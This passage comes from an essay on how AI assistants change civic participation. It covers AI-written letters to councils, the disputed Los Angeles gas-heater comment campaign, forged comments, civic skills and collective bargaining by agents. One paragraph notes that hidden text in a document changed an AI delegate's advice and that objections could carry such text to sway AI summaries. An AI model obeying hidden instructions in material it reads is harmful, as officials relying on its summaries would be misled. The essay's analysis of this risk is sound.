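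The dissidents were activists before they had agents, so the agents add to what they can do and may not replace any organizing. Gladstein also looks forward to activists running models on their own devices, where AI companies could not monitor or censor them.

AI may help communities that face data centres make decisions together. In Brookings' *Could AI help communities navigate the data center boom?* (2026), a working group asked whether AI could help them do this better. In the town with the planned data centre, an assistant might help tenants and homeowners work out a joint position before they approach the council.

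Most trials so far have tested whether an agent expresses its user's stated views, with mixed results. Hall's agents often voted differently from the students they represented, while most people in the DeepMind study felt their agent was accurate. None of these trials measured whether people with agents later joined, left or founded an organization, or whether a group that used agents got better at winning concessions.

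## Do officials still respond when a message costs nothing to send?

An objection to the data centre written by an assistant helps a resident only if the council pays attention to it. In one large experiment, American legislators answered AI-written letters almost as often as human ones, and a flood of emails may have helped to defeat pollution rules in Los Angeles. But if officials suspect that a letter took two minutes to write instead of an evening, or that the person named at the bottom never saw it, they have reason to pay less attention to all letters.

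### What an evening's work told the council

Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, used a mathematical model to explain why a political leader should care how many people protest. Each person in the model knows something the leader doesn't, such as how a policy has affected them. Acting takes effort, so people with mild complaints stay at home. People with worse complaints may act, even though they could leave it to others, because they might change the leader's decision. The leader can count the people who acted, and a large number suggests that something is wrong.

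The number of people who act can mislead a leader, because some people with extreme views act regardless of what they know, in order to manipulate the leader, and others hold back strategically or don't care enough to act. A resident who opposes all building nearby would write to the council whether or not data centres are noisy, so the council learns nothing about noise from that letter. Lohmann (1994), in *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action*, even found that political action before a vote can make a bad result more likely.

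To see what happens when writing to officials becomes easier, suppose that 500 residents strongly oppose the data centre and 5,000 mildly oppose it.

| | Objecting takes an evening | An assistant does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Objections from the 500 who care strongly | 200 (40% of them) | 450 (90%) |
| Objections from the 5,000 who care mildly | 50 (1%) | 3,000 (60%) |
| Total | 250 | 3,450 |
| Share from people who care strongly | 80% | 13% |

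*Objections to the data centre, with invented figures.*

The odds that a particular letter comes from someone who cares strongly are

(S ÷ M) × (s ÷ m),

where S and M are the numbers of residents who care strongly and mildly, and s and m are the shares of those residents who write. S ÷ M is one tenth in both cases. When a letter takes an evening, people who care strongly are 40 times as likely to write one, so the odds are 4 to 1. With assistants they are only 1.5 times as likely, and the odds fall to 3 to 20.

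The second count is a much better measure of how many people object, since it includes 63% of the opponents instead of 5%, but it is a worse guide to who would act again. Suppose the council is also considering a warehouse that has 5,500 opponents too, only 100 of whom care strongly. At the same rates, the council would receive 94 letters about the warehouse and 250 about the data centre without AI assistants, and 3,330 and 3,450 with them. From these last two counts, the councillors could hardly tell which plan might fill a public meeting or lose them their seats.

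Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, similarly argued in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public engagement depends on "some friction, some effort", and AI can reduce the effort to zero.

However, the number of letters a council received used to depend partly on how much free time people had. If AI assistants bring in letters from tenants who cared strongly but had no time to write, the council learns about concerns it previously missed.

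Letters can also prompt officials to look into an issue. Rasmusen (1993) suggested that people send politicians messages with no real content in the hope that the politicians will study the matter and agree with them. A few hundred AI-written letters could still prompt a council to study an issue it had overlooked, but they would be less effective if every item on the agenda attracted three thousand letters.

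### Could legislators tell who wrote the letter?

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators treat AI-written letters differently from those written by people. They describe the results in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, on those letters and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 American state legislators, with four or five going to each.

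Legislators' reply rate was only about two percentage points lower for the AI-written emails. The rates were nearly identical on gun control and health care. On education, the AI-written emails received slightly more replies, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their reply rate was lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but only by about four points.

The human letters came from students following a brief, not from constituents with a complaint. The experiment therefore tested whether AI could write a convincing letter, and does not show whether an office can recognize a real constituent. A reply also does not always mean that the letter convinced anyone, because a puzzled answer counts the same as a warm one. One AI-written email began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter," and a legislator wrote back to ask whether Rebecca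 was really the sender's name, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*.

Getting a reply is also much easier than changing a vote. Each legislator received only a handful of emails over the whole experiment, so it can't show how an office reacts to thousands in a week.

Kreps and Kriner advised legislators to watch for letters with no specific details about the district. That advice is now much less useful, because an AI assistant given its user's street and the planning application can easily supply such details. They also hoped that software would help, since researchers had built detectors that were right nearly 90% of the time. Suppose a council receives 1,000 letters, 100 of them written by AI, and its detector misclassifies 10% of each kind. It would flag 90 AI-written letters and 90 human-written ones, so half of the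 flagged letters would be written by people. Even a perfect detector could not distinguish a forged letter written by AI from a tenant's sincere objection drafted with AI.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would have charged manufacturers a fee on gas furnaces and water heaters to shift sales towards electric ones. The district's staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years and expected them to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, but this one attracted more than 20,000 opposing emails. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

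Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the emails. He had hired CiviClick, which advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Klink is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

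The evidence doesn't fully support that headline. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied that the company had used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools that personalize messages. Clevinger said that CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people from its database. About 4% of them would have had to agree to send a message, which is possible, so the total alone doesn't prove forgery.

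The individual emails look more suspicious. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails, and only five answered. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of people who knew nothing could be from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, since someone who discovers a forged email in their name has more reason to reply than someone who sent one and forgot.

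Groups that had supported the rules later built a searchable database of the comments, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*. They found that political firms, mainly CiviClick and a Sacramento company called Swing Strategies, had submitted the vast majority in bulk. Firms can submit comments in bulk with everyone's permission, though, and the database doesn't establish how many people gave it. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, which had also backed the rules. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote about the case that month, and the district's own checks had been inconclusive.

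### Did the emails change the vote?

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said that the platform "made the ultimate difference", though a consultant has an obvious interest in saying so. The rules would have passed if two members had switched sides, so the emails could have decided the vote by persuading only two people.

But the board had several other reasons to vote no. On the day of the vote, the US attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue the board if it passed "illegal bans or penalties on gas appliances", according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*. Southern California Gas and its allies had persuaded officials from dozens of cities to oppose the rules, and more than 200 people spoke for or against them at the meeting. Janet Nguyen, who voted no, said the rules would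 punish ordinary people by making appliances more expensive. None of the members Floodlight quoted mentioned the emails, although politicians rarely admit that emails changed their minds. The board also voted 7 to 4 to consider weaker rules, as you would expect if members were really concerned about cost.

Klink described the emails as one part of a campaign that included almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups. Those allies had leverage of their own, and the federal government could sue. So the case is poor evidence that mass unconnected messages can defeat a rule without support from organizations.

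The emails may also have had more effect because they were unusual. Klink said the district's staff were not used to getting tens of thousands of them. If other campaigns copy the tactic, officials will learn how little they can infer from it, much as Tufekci thinks governments have learned to infer less from marches that began with a hashtag.

### Forged names and borrowed words

A tenant who asks an AI assistant to write an objection has chosen to take part, though the letter may be weak evidence of how strongly the tenant feels. A forged letter uses the name of someone who has not chosen to take part, so it is false evidence that this person holds the view at all. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*, a recommendation from ACUS, which advises US federal agencies on procedure, treats the three kinds of comment in its title as separate problems. One comment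 can be all three, but an honest AI-drafted letter from a single resident is only computer-generated.

Impersonation predates current AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. One campaign against net neutrality produced more than eight million of them, and a college student who supported net neutrality produced seven million with a simple script. Kreps and Kriner point out that these were easy to spot because only 6% of the comments were unique. New York's attorney general later fined companies involved in the fake comments, though Techdirt considered the fine far too small (*NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine*, 2023).

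More recent campaigns have also used people's names without their consent. Regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area received emails opposing air-quality rules, but ten of the supposed senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent them. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about them. Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments in favour of a Trump administration proposal on retirement savings and found some in the names of dead people, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). People can forge letters without AI, but AI lets them word each one differently, so officials can no longer find forgeries just by looking for duplicates.

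In September 2026 California's governor signed a law, written by Cabaldon, that prohibits knowingly using AI to pretend that a person has contacted a government agency. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), still allows people to use AI for their own participation if its volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". Legislators approved the final version 74–0 and 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026).

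Cities and counties supported the bill. Cabaldon said that automated requests and comments were already overwhelming small local governments, according to KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026). Two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected to an earlier version because they thought it would create barriers to participation and do little about fraud. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1159* (2026), proposed the clauses that protect personal use of AI and forbid impersonation.

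The new ban covers only impersonation that involves AI. If CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not have applied to its emails even if every name had been forged. Other fraud laws might have. It is also unclear how much participation counts as ordinary. An assistant with standing instructions to oppose anything noisy could file more objections in a month than its user's neighbours file in a lifetime, and a court might have to decide whether that is too many.

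### When officials look for arguments instead of counting

Many formal procedures do not require officials to count messages. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US federal rulemaking law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Both have worked in federal jobs that involved reading and answering comments, and they think a large total can hide the few useful ones.

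English planning works similarly, since councils must decide applications on planning grounds. Objector, the platform for residents who oppose nearby developments, scans an application for possible grounds for objection, ranks them as high, medium or low impact, and writes letters, speeches and videos, according to a Guardian report that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. The couple who built it estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours opposing plans to turn a building near their home into a mosque.

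Letters that take no effort to send lose much less of their value when officials read them for their arguments. If an AI assistant finds that the data centre's noise survey measured the wrong street, the council has to take the point as seriously as if the association's lawyer had made it. A thousand more letters making the same point would only give the council more to read. AI assistance could therefore reduce the advantage of people who can afford a lawyer, at least until the council rejects a good argument and someone has to pay to go to court.

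Experts told the Guardian that tools like Objector could bring the planning system to a halt. To check this, one would need to compare an area before and after its residents began using such tools, looking at the number of objections, the time taken to decide applications and the share refused.

Comment counts still get attention even when the law doesn't require officials to consider them. In 2026, reporters cited 500,000 comments on proposed changes to federal grants as a sign of public interest. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) reports that the site had published only 164,654. Until September, anyone who attached a file could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the public count. When Marcum and Haddad tested this on another proposal, the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. A notice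 about the safety of one aircraft model shows 656,575 comments received and four published.

Federal agencies also publish far more comments on proposed rules than they used to. Marcum and Paine calculated an average of 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. The first increase came long before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused it. Most proposals still attract few comments, and a small number of heavily publicized ones account for much of the total.

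Agencies have long had a way to deal with form letters. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, publishes one copy to stand for thousands of identical ones. On a recent proposal about which waters federal law protects, it received 121,798 comments and published 2,095. This method works badly if an AI assistant rewords each letter, because staff then have to recognize that thousands of different texts make the same point.

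Officials can also use AI to process the messages they receive, as Cambridge's council did, and California has used it to sort comments about AI's effect on jobs. Assistants may therefore write letters that only other AI systems read. A good summary would preserve the argument about the noise survey but could easily lose the anger of the person who lives next to the site. Senders could also manipulate the summary. Hall changed an AI delegate's advice by adding hidden text to a document, and an objection could contain such text too.

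US federal agencies are experimenting with AI in rulemaking, and former officials have warned that courts could overturn the resulting decisions, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). For example, if an AI summary leaves out the one comment with a serious new argument, an opponent could tell the court that the agency never considered the argument.

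### What could replace the lost signal?

Identity checks are the most direct remedy for impersonation. After the CiviClick emails, the Los Angeles air district began considering human verification for every comment. Such a check could have prevented much of the uncertainty about who sent the emails. But identity checks do little to show how much people care. All 3,450 letter-writers in the invented town would pass, because they are all real people.

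Checks also discourage some of the people officials most need to hear from. Kelly Hickler, who works on community engagement for planners, told Planning Magazine that people may stay away if they fear their personal data will leak, and suggested asking only for a postcode. This is easier on residents but would do little to stop a forger who has a mailing list. Another suggestion in the same article is to verify people first and then let them comment anonymously, which would protect a tenant who does not want the landlord to see an objection.

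Random sampling takes less work, because the council contacts only some of the senders. It could ask each of them whether they sent the letter and how strongly they feel. If 100 people in the invented town answered and 13 said they cared strongly, the council could estimate that between about 8% and 21% of all the letter-writers care strongly. The main difficulty is getting 100 answers. At the response rate in Los Angeles, the council would have to contact more than 3,400 people, which is almost everyone who wrote. And once residents know what the question is for, they can all claim to care strongly, or have their assistants claim it for them.

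Officials could also treat the messages as a rough opinion poll, since they now better reflect how widely a view is held. But people who write are not a random sample, and the 3,450 letters would not show how many residents want the data centre's jobs and tax revenue but have not said so. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators pay for proper polls instead. If the town has 20,000 adults, a random poll of 400 could estimate the share who oppose the plan to within about four or five percentage points.

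A proper poll would be far more representative than the letters or Tuesday's meeting, and shift workers could answer as easily as anyone else. However, the council would choose the question and decide when to ask it. It would not learn from a poll about the data centre that tenants are furious about something else. The poll also would not show how many opponents would campaign against a councillor, although the council could ask them to guess.

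Kreps and Kriner's other suggestion is to hold more town meetings. Attending one still takes an evening, even if an AI assistant helps with the preparation, so turning up again shows officials that someone cares enough to make the effort. It also brings back the bias towards people who have the time. Councils could reduce that bias by paying for childcare or meeting at several times of day, and they would still learn who was willing to come.

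The two hundred members of the residents' association already show their commitment by paying dues and turning up every month. If officials come to trust letters less, they may listen more to groups like this one, especially if they can verify membership. That would make organizing more worthwhile. But a tenant who belongs to no group, and whose handwritten letter once stood out, would have less influence than before AI assistants arrived.

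## What do people lose when an assistant does the work of taking part?

A committee of the residents' association might spend four evenings writing its objection to the data centre, while an AI assistant could write one in a few minutes. But by working together on those evenings, members may also learn skills such as running a meeting, come to trust each other, and form a shared view of what they want. If so, an association that leaves the work to an assistant could send better letters and still become less able to sue, campaign or bargain.

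### Do associations teach people to take part?

Civic skills are the communication and organizing abilities that people need for political activity. Brady, Verba and Schlozman (1995), in *Beyond SES*, treated them as a resource, like time and money, and found that these resources strongly affected how much people took part in politics. People start learning civic skills when young and keep developing them as adults at work, in organizations, and in churches and synagogues.

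*Voice and Equality*, a book by the same three political scientists, is based on a survey of more than 15,000 Americans and long interviews with 2,517 of them. The survey asked whether and where people had attended or organized a meeting, written a letter or made a speech (Baggetta, Lim and colleagues, 2012, *Learning Civic Leadership*). In The American Prospect, the three political scientists reported that a blue-collar worker was more likely to practise such skills in church than in a union, because so few blue-collar workers belonged to unions. Churches offered this practice fairly equally to rich and poor, but in organizations generally, people with the highest incomes were three times as likely as those with the lowest to be active members.

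An AI assistant can now write the letter for anyone, including a tenant who never had a job or a club that taught letter-writing. But the tenant does not learn the skill this way, and will still need to speak at the hearing.

Some researchers doubt that associations teach people much about politics. Van der Meer and van Ingen (2009), in *Schools of democracy*, analysed a survey of 28,439 people in 17 European countries. In every country, people involved in associations were more politically active than people who were not. If this was because they had learned from working with each other, sports and social clubs, where members spend the most time together, should have had the strongest link with political action, but they had the weakest. People who had only joined or donated should have been little different from outsiders, but they were much more active. Taking account of political interest,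 trust and confidence mostly reduced the link by only 10% to 20%. Van der Meer and van Ingen concluded that associations are "pools of democracy", which attract people who are already active, rather than schools that make them so.

The survey questioned each person only once, so it could not show which came first. A Dutch panel study that questioned the same people every year allows a better test, and its results point the same way. People who later joined an association were already more politically engaged than other non-members. In the year or two after joining, their political interest, confidence and activity changed no more than those of people who stayed out. People who left did not lose interest in politics any faster than those who remained.

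These results don't rule out some kinds of learning. The European survey counted a single act, such as signing a petition, as political action, so it could not distinguish someone who had signed once from someone who had learned to run a campaign. In the Dutch panel, too few people joined each kind of association to separate the effects of unions from those of sports clubs. Still, it seems unlikely that people will lose interest in politics just because they use AI assistants instead of joining associations.

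An association of active people can be powerful even if it teaches them nothing. Van der Meer and van Ingen themselves suggested that associations may balance or resist government power by combining their members' skills. AI assistants could also weaken an association by drawing skilled members away. If the town's most capable campaigners can do everything from home, the residents' association may have fewer people able to lead it.

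### Which civic work teaches people something?

Much of the work of running an association is dull, and a leader who hands that work to an assistant may lose very little. Baggetta and colleagues surveyed 1,624 elected volunteer leaders of the Sierra Club, about half of all those on its executive committees. The median leader gave the club 15 hours a month. On average, leaders spent almost a quarter of their time on administration, such as newsletters and email, and another 23% in meetings. About 13% went to outreach, such as lobbying officials and testifying at hearings, and less than 5% to recruiting people for events or persuading members to become active.

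The survey listed 19 skills and asked leaders whether each had improved through their service. About 62% said they had got better at listening and 48% at running a meeting, but only 18% said they had got better at holding others accountable. Baggetta and colleagues then compared leaders who divided their time differently, controlling for their total hours, training and years in the club.

| Activity taking a larger share of a leader's time | Managing oneself | Managing others | Public work, such as campaigns and speeches |
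|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |
| Meetings | Less improvement | Less improvement | No clear link |
| Outreach | No clear link | Not reported | More improvement |
| Recruiting and activating members | No clear link | More improvement | More improvement |

*How Sierra Club leaders' use of time related to the skills they said had improved, from Baggetta and colleagues.*

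So a leader could probably let an assistant produce the newsletter without learning any less. That might save a leader who gives 15 hours a month up to three and a half hours, which is the total time administration takes. Recruiting takes less than 45 minutes, so automating it would save little time and could deprive the leader of the most useful practice. An assistant can easily do either job, and a busy leader may not consider which one is worth keeping.

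In the Sierra Club, leaders who spent more of their time in meetings reported less improvement. This weakens one possible defense of civic delegation, that leaders could spend the time they save in meetings. Baggetta and colleagues had no data on how the meetings ran, but suspected that leaders mostly read out committee reports and made few decisions together. The researchers recommended improving meetings rather than holding fewer of them. Leaders might also spend the saved time on something other than the club.

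The leaders judged their own progress, and it is unclear whether recruiting made them better at it or whether people who were already good at it chose to do more. The survey also measured skills but not trust. Tufekci thought that dull tasks such as running Montgomery's car pool taught people whom they could rely on, and putting together a newsletter might do the same.

### Does relying on AI weaken people's own abilities?

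Several recent experiments have tested how people perform after losing access to AI help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 Americans worked on fraction problems. About half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant for the first twelve problems that would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. Those given the assistant earlier solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

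That gap was probably an overestimate. The researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers, so more of the weaker participants stayed in that group. In the second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers tested everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points, 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment, on reading comprehension, produced a similar pattern.

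How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had an assistant. But people chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them could explain the gap. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports similar results with logic puzzles. People asked a simulated assistant for help more often when they had to give up less to get it, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Their later performance was more closely related to how much reasoning they had done themselves than to how often they had asked. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study in which programmers with access to AI understood and debugged code less well, especially if they used the AI passively.

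In these experiments people mostly missed a chance to practise rather than losing a skill they already had. The best-known evidence of loss comes from 19 experienced doctors who began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In the procedures they did without AI, the share in which they found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors' performance did not significantly decline. In surveys, people who use AI heavily also tend to do worse on measures of critical thinking, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that this "does not establish skill decline". People who find such thinking hard may use AI more.

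This evidence comes from conditions unlike those of civic life. Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes, participants worked alone on problems with a right answer, and their pay didn't depend on getting it. A residents' association has years to learn, and much of that learning is about how to deal with other people. Residents also usually keep their assistants. They would have to manage without one mainly at moments like a public hearing, when a councillor asks about the noise survey in a letter they barely read. Researchers could test how well residents manage by having some write their objections alone, some with hints and some with a finished AI draft, then having a panel question them all.

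The closest evidence from civic life concerns Change.org, a petition website that gave its users an AI writing tool. The tool changed the petitions' style and vocabulary but did not improve their results, according to *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025). The paper suggests, as a hypothesis rather than a finding, that people felt less ownership of petitions AI had helped to write and so made less effort to share them. Readers may also have distrusted text that looked machine-written, or the tool may not have improved the petitions' substance.

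### Ties between members

Even an experienced campaigner can do little alone. Lin and Ganz teach organizing as five practices: building relationships, telling stories, planning strategy, taking action, and creating a structure for the group. People learn these by doing them and then teach others, who go on to lead. A member who leaves the work to an assistant gets less practice and has less to teach others.

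Lin and Ganz argue from experience and do not measure the resulting ties. The Hong Kong protest experiment offers some support, because students who attended one protest were more likely to return only if enough of their classmates had received the same incentive. In the Dutch panel, the effect on ties was small. The number of people new members discussed politics with, on average about two, grew by 0.08 a year relative to those who stayed out. But the researchers deliberately left out conversations with fellow members, which are the ties an association most needs when it has to act.

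An assistant does not have to replace these ties. If it reads planning documents for a parent, the parent could spend that evening with the neighbours. The risk is greater when the task was the reason to meet. Four volunteers who have to write an objection together will get to know each other, but if each of them can get a finished draft at home, they may never meet.

### How a group decides what it wants

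AI systems that collect people's views are generally designed as if those views already exist. Farrell and Han argue that people often form their interests inside lasting groups, by working on a shared problem with others who see it differently. A tenant might join the residents' association because of noise, learn from a neighbour that the data centre could raise electricity bills, and end up caring more about the bills. An assistant that interviewed the tenant before the first meeting would have recorded only the concern about noise.

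Farrell and Han also see politics as a game that people expect to keep playing. Losers accept defeat because they may win next time, and groups compromise because they will need each other again. Farrell and Han contrast this with citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people meet for a limited time to discuss an issue.

One of their examples, from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, is the argument over an algorithm that decides which Americans receive donated kidneys. Its designers had to choose how much weight to give to factors such as age and medical history, which could determine who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to share it with patients and donors' families. They took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. The debate changed people's ideas of what a fair algorithm would be, so a poll at the start would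 have missed some of what they eventually agreed on.

The Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling divided the members of ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition. Doran Schrantz, then the executive director, recalled how suburban white women who opposed the ruling felt about the coalition: "I am part of this thing, and now it is constraining me". Schrantz brought together leaders from each part of ISAIAH. They restated the goals they shared, worked out where each group could pursue its own interests, and agreed to stay together without settling the question of abortion.

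Suppose ISAIAH's members had never met, and each had an AI assistant report their views on the ruling. A majority vote would have committed the coalition to one side and given the other side a reason to leave. A search for a statement everyone could accept might have produced something as bland as the winning statements on Habermolt. Neither method would have produced the agreement the members actually reached, which was to keep working together on other things despite their disagreement.

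A better system could ask what people would trade, and might even propose that deal. The members would still need a reason to trust it. A group should stay in the coalition if

p × V > g,

where V is what the coalition's future victories are worth to it, g is what it would gain by leaving to campaign on abortion, and p is its confidence that the others will keep their side of the deal. If V is 10 and g is 3, the group should stay as long as it is more than 30% confident. Assistants could ask their users for rough values of V and g, though Hall's agents mostly failed to learn what their students would trade away. The value of p depends on how the other groups have behaved before. ISAIAH's leaders had been negotiating with each other in regular meetings for years, so they had good evidence about this. People who had only ever sent in their preferences separately would have had none.

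However, most of ISAIAH's members had also delegated the negotiation, to leaders who belonged to their own communities and could go back and defend the result. The case suggests that a representative needs standing with both sides, which an assistant that answers only to its user would lack, but it doesn't show that people must do all the work of politics themselves. Schrantz is also a leader explaining a success, and the coalition might have survived for other reasons, such as the prospect of passing the social legislation it helped to win the next year.

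Farrell and Han do not think lasting groups are always good for democracy. Civic associations in Germany helped the Nazis rise in the 1920s and 1930s. A group that shapes its members' views can make members more willing to compromise, but it can also make them more extreme. In that case, an assistant that gives them information from outside the group could be a useful corrective.

### AI inside the meeting

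AI can also help people work together. Lin and Ganz have used it to analyse conversations in leadership teams they coach. If the analysis shows, for example, that a team's coordinator does 80% of the talking, the coach can ask the whole team whether this fits the rules they agreed on. This could make meetings like the Sierra Club's more useful, although Lin and Ganz give no figures on whether the teams improved.

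Farrell and Han suggest that AI systems that look for common ground might help a group with competing interests as well as a panel of strangers. They are more worried about campaigns that use AI to send each kind of voter a different appeal. This may win votes more cheaply than building a community, but those voters would have little in common to hold them together when an issue divided them. A residents' association could make the same mistake if it had an assistant promise quiet nights to one street and lower bills to another, and the residents never discussed together which mattered more.

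In a 2025 article, Farrell and Han argued that there is little research on AI and traditional democratic organizations because researchers prefer new ways of collecting opinions. Work published since then has done little to fill the gap. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) agree that AI should add to active citizenship, not replace it. They want AI to make information easier to get, but not to rush people through the slow work of understanding each other and changing their minds. Yet their main examples are online platforms such as Pol.is, which groups participants by opinion and does not require them to belong to any organization. The experiments on skills tested people working alone, and the Change.org study covered petitions. None of this work compares associations that adopted AI assistants with similar ones that did not, to see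 which kept more members, trained more leaders or won more of what they asked for.

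## Can citizens' AI assistants bargain with companies and governments that have stronger ones?

Some writers hope that AI assistants will let people who have never met bargain as a group, without spending years building an association first.

An assistant could protect its user from surveillance, manipulation and fraud. It could also assert its user's rights and argue for their interests when someone else is making a decision that affects them. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that people who use online platforms seldom act together because it takes too much effort, and that assistants could take on some of that effort.

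The most ambitious version of this hope is Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbours could settle their dispute with a private deal. Krier imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences and can bargain instantly. A delivery lorry's agent might pay the people on a street for the lorry's diesel fumes, or take another route if they asked too much. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form "a powerful digital union" and name a price. ARIA, a British government research agency, has a programme with similar aims. In the programme's thesis, Obadia (2026) envisions agents that "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify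 on our behalf".

A union can demand higher pay because its members can stop work. The 10,000 residents can demand payment only if they can stop the emissions. The owner has to pay them if the law lets them block the factory's plan, but can ignore them if the law already permits the emissions, however quickly their agents formed a coalition. Krier accepts that agents cannot settle who starts with which rights, and leaves this to courts and democratic politics. He also relies on the state to enforce the deals.

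Krier has a more detailed proposal for a developer who needs every homeowner's agreement. Each homeowner would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would use these figures to make one offer that pays everyone the same price. Krier thinks homeowners would gain nothing by exaggerating, but that is true only if no single household can move the price. If three households would accept 10, 20 and 60, the common price has to be 60, and the third household might get more by claiming 80. If people persistently name absurd prices, Krier would charge them a regular tax on the amount they claim.

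### A pledge to leave

Customers have leverage if they can take their business elsewhere. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year from each of its 1,000 customers, who want a concession that would cost it 20,000 a year. Losing one customer costs the firm 100 a year, too little to change its decision. If 201 customers leave, the firm loses 20,100 a year, more than the concession would have cost.

No customer wants to be the only one to leave a supplier, which is a case of the collective action problem. Assistants could arrange a pledge to leave only if at least 201 people sign, just as some crowdfunding sites charge backers only if a project reaches its target. They could also find the other customers, work out a shared demand, compare rival suppliers and cancel all the accounts on the same day, which might take volunteers months to organize.

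The firm will want to know how many signers would really leave. It should give in if

n × k × m > C,

where n is the number of signers, k is the share of them it expects to leave, m is what it earns from each customer and C is the cost of the concession. If the firm expects every signer to leave, 201 signatures are enough. If it expects half of them to, the customers need 401. If it expects only a fifth of them to, even 1,000 signatures would not be enough.

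An assistant cannot make its user willing to accept the trouble of leaving. Suppose the concession is worth 20 to each customer, and the time and trouble of changing supplier are as bad as losing 50. If the firm refused, each signer would do better to break the pledge and stay. The assistants could collect a deposit of 60 from each signer, who would lose it by staying, so that leaving became the better choice. But signing would then be a gamble between gaining 20 and losing 50. Even if one customer's signature would definitely decide whether the pledge went ahead, they should sign only if they were more than 71% confident that the firm would give in. If the firm did give in, customers who hadn't signed would get the concession too.

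The firm can also divide the signers by offering some of them private discounts large enough to cover their lost deposits. If exactly 201 people have signed, it can defeat the pledge by winning over one of them. If 300 have signed, it has to win over 100. At 70 each, that would cost 7,000, still much less than the concession.

Employers have long used similar tactics against unions. Unions pay strikers from a common fund, and members who have worked together for years are harder to buy off one at a time. An assistant could manage such a fund, but people would still have to pay into it. Forethought, a research group, expects AI to help groups hold each other to account, and an assistant could report who had broken the pledge. Such a report would matter more if the signers knew each other and cared what the others thought.

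### When the other side has agents too

So far only the customers have had agents. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that giving everyone a loyal AI representative would not solve gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people slowly lose influence over society as AI takes over more of what they do. Kulveit says it would be strange if companies and governments had no representatives of their own, and they could spend far more on computing power to make theirs more capable.

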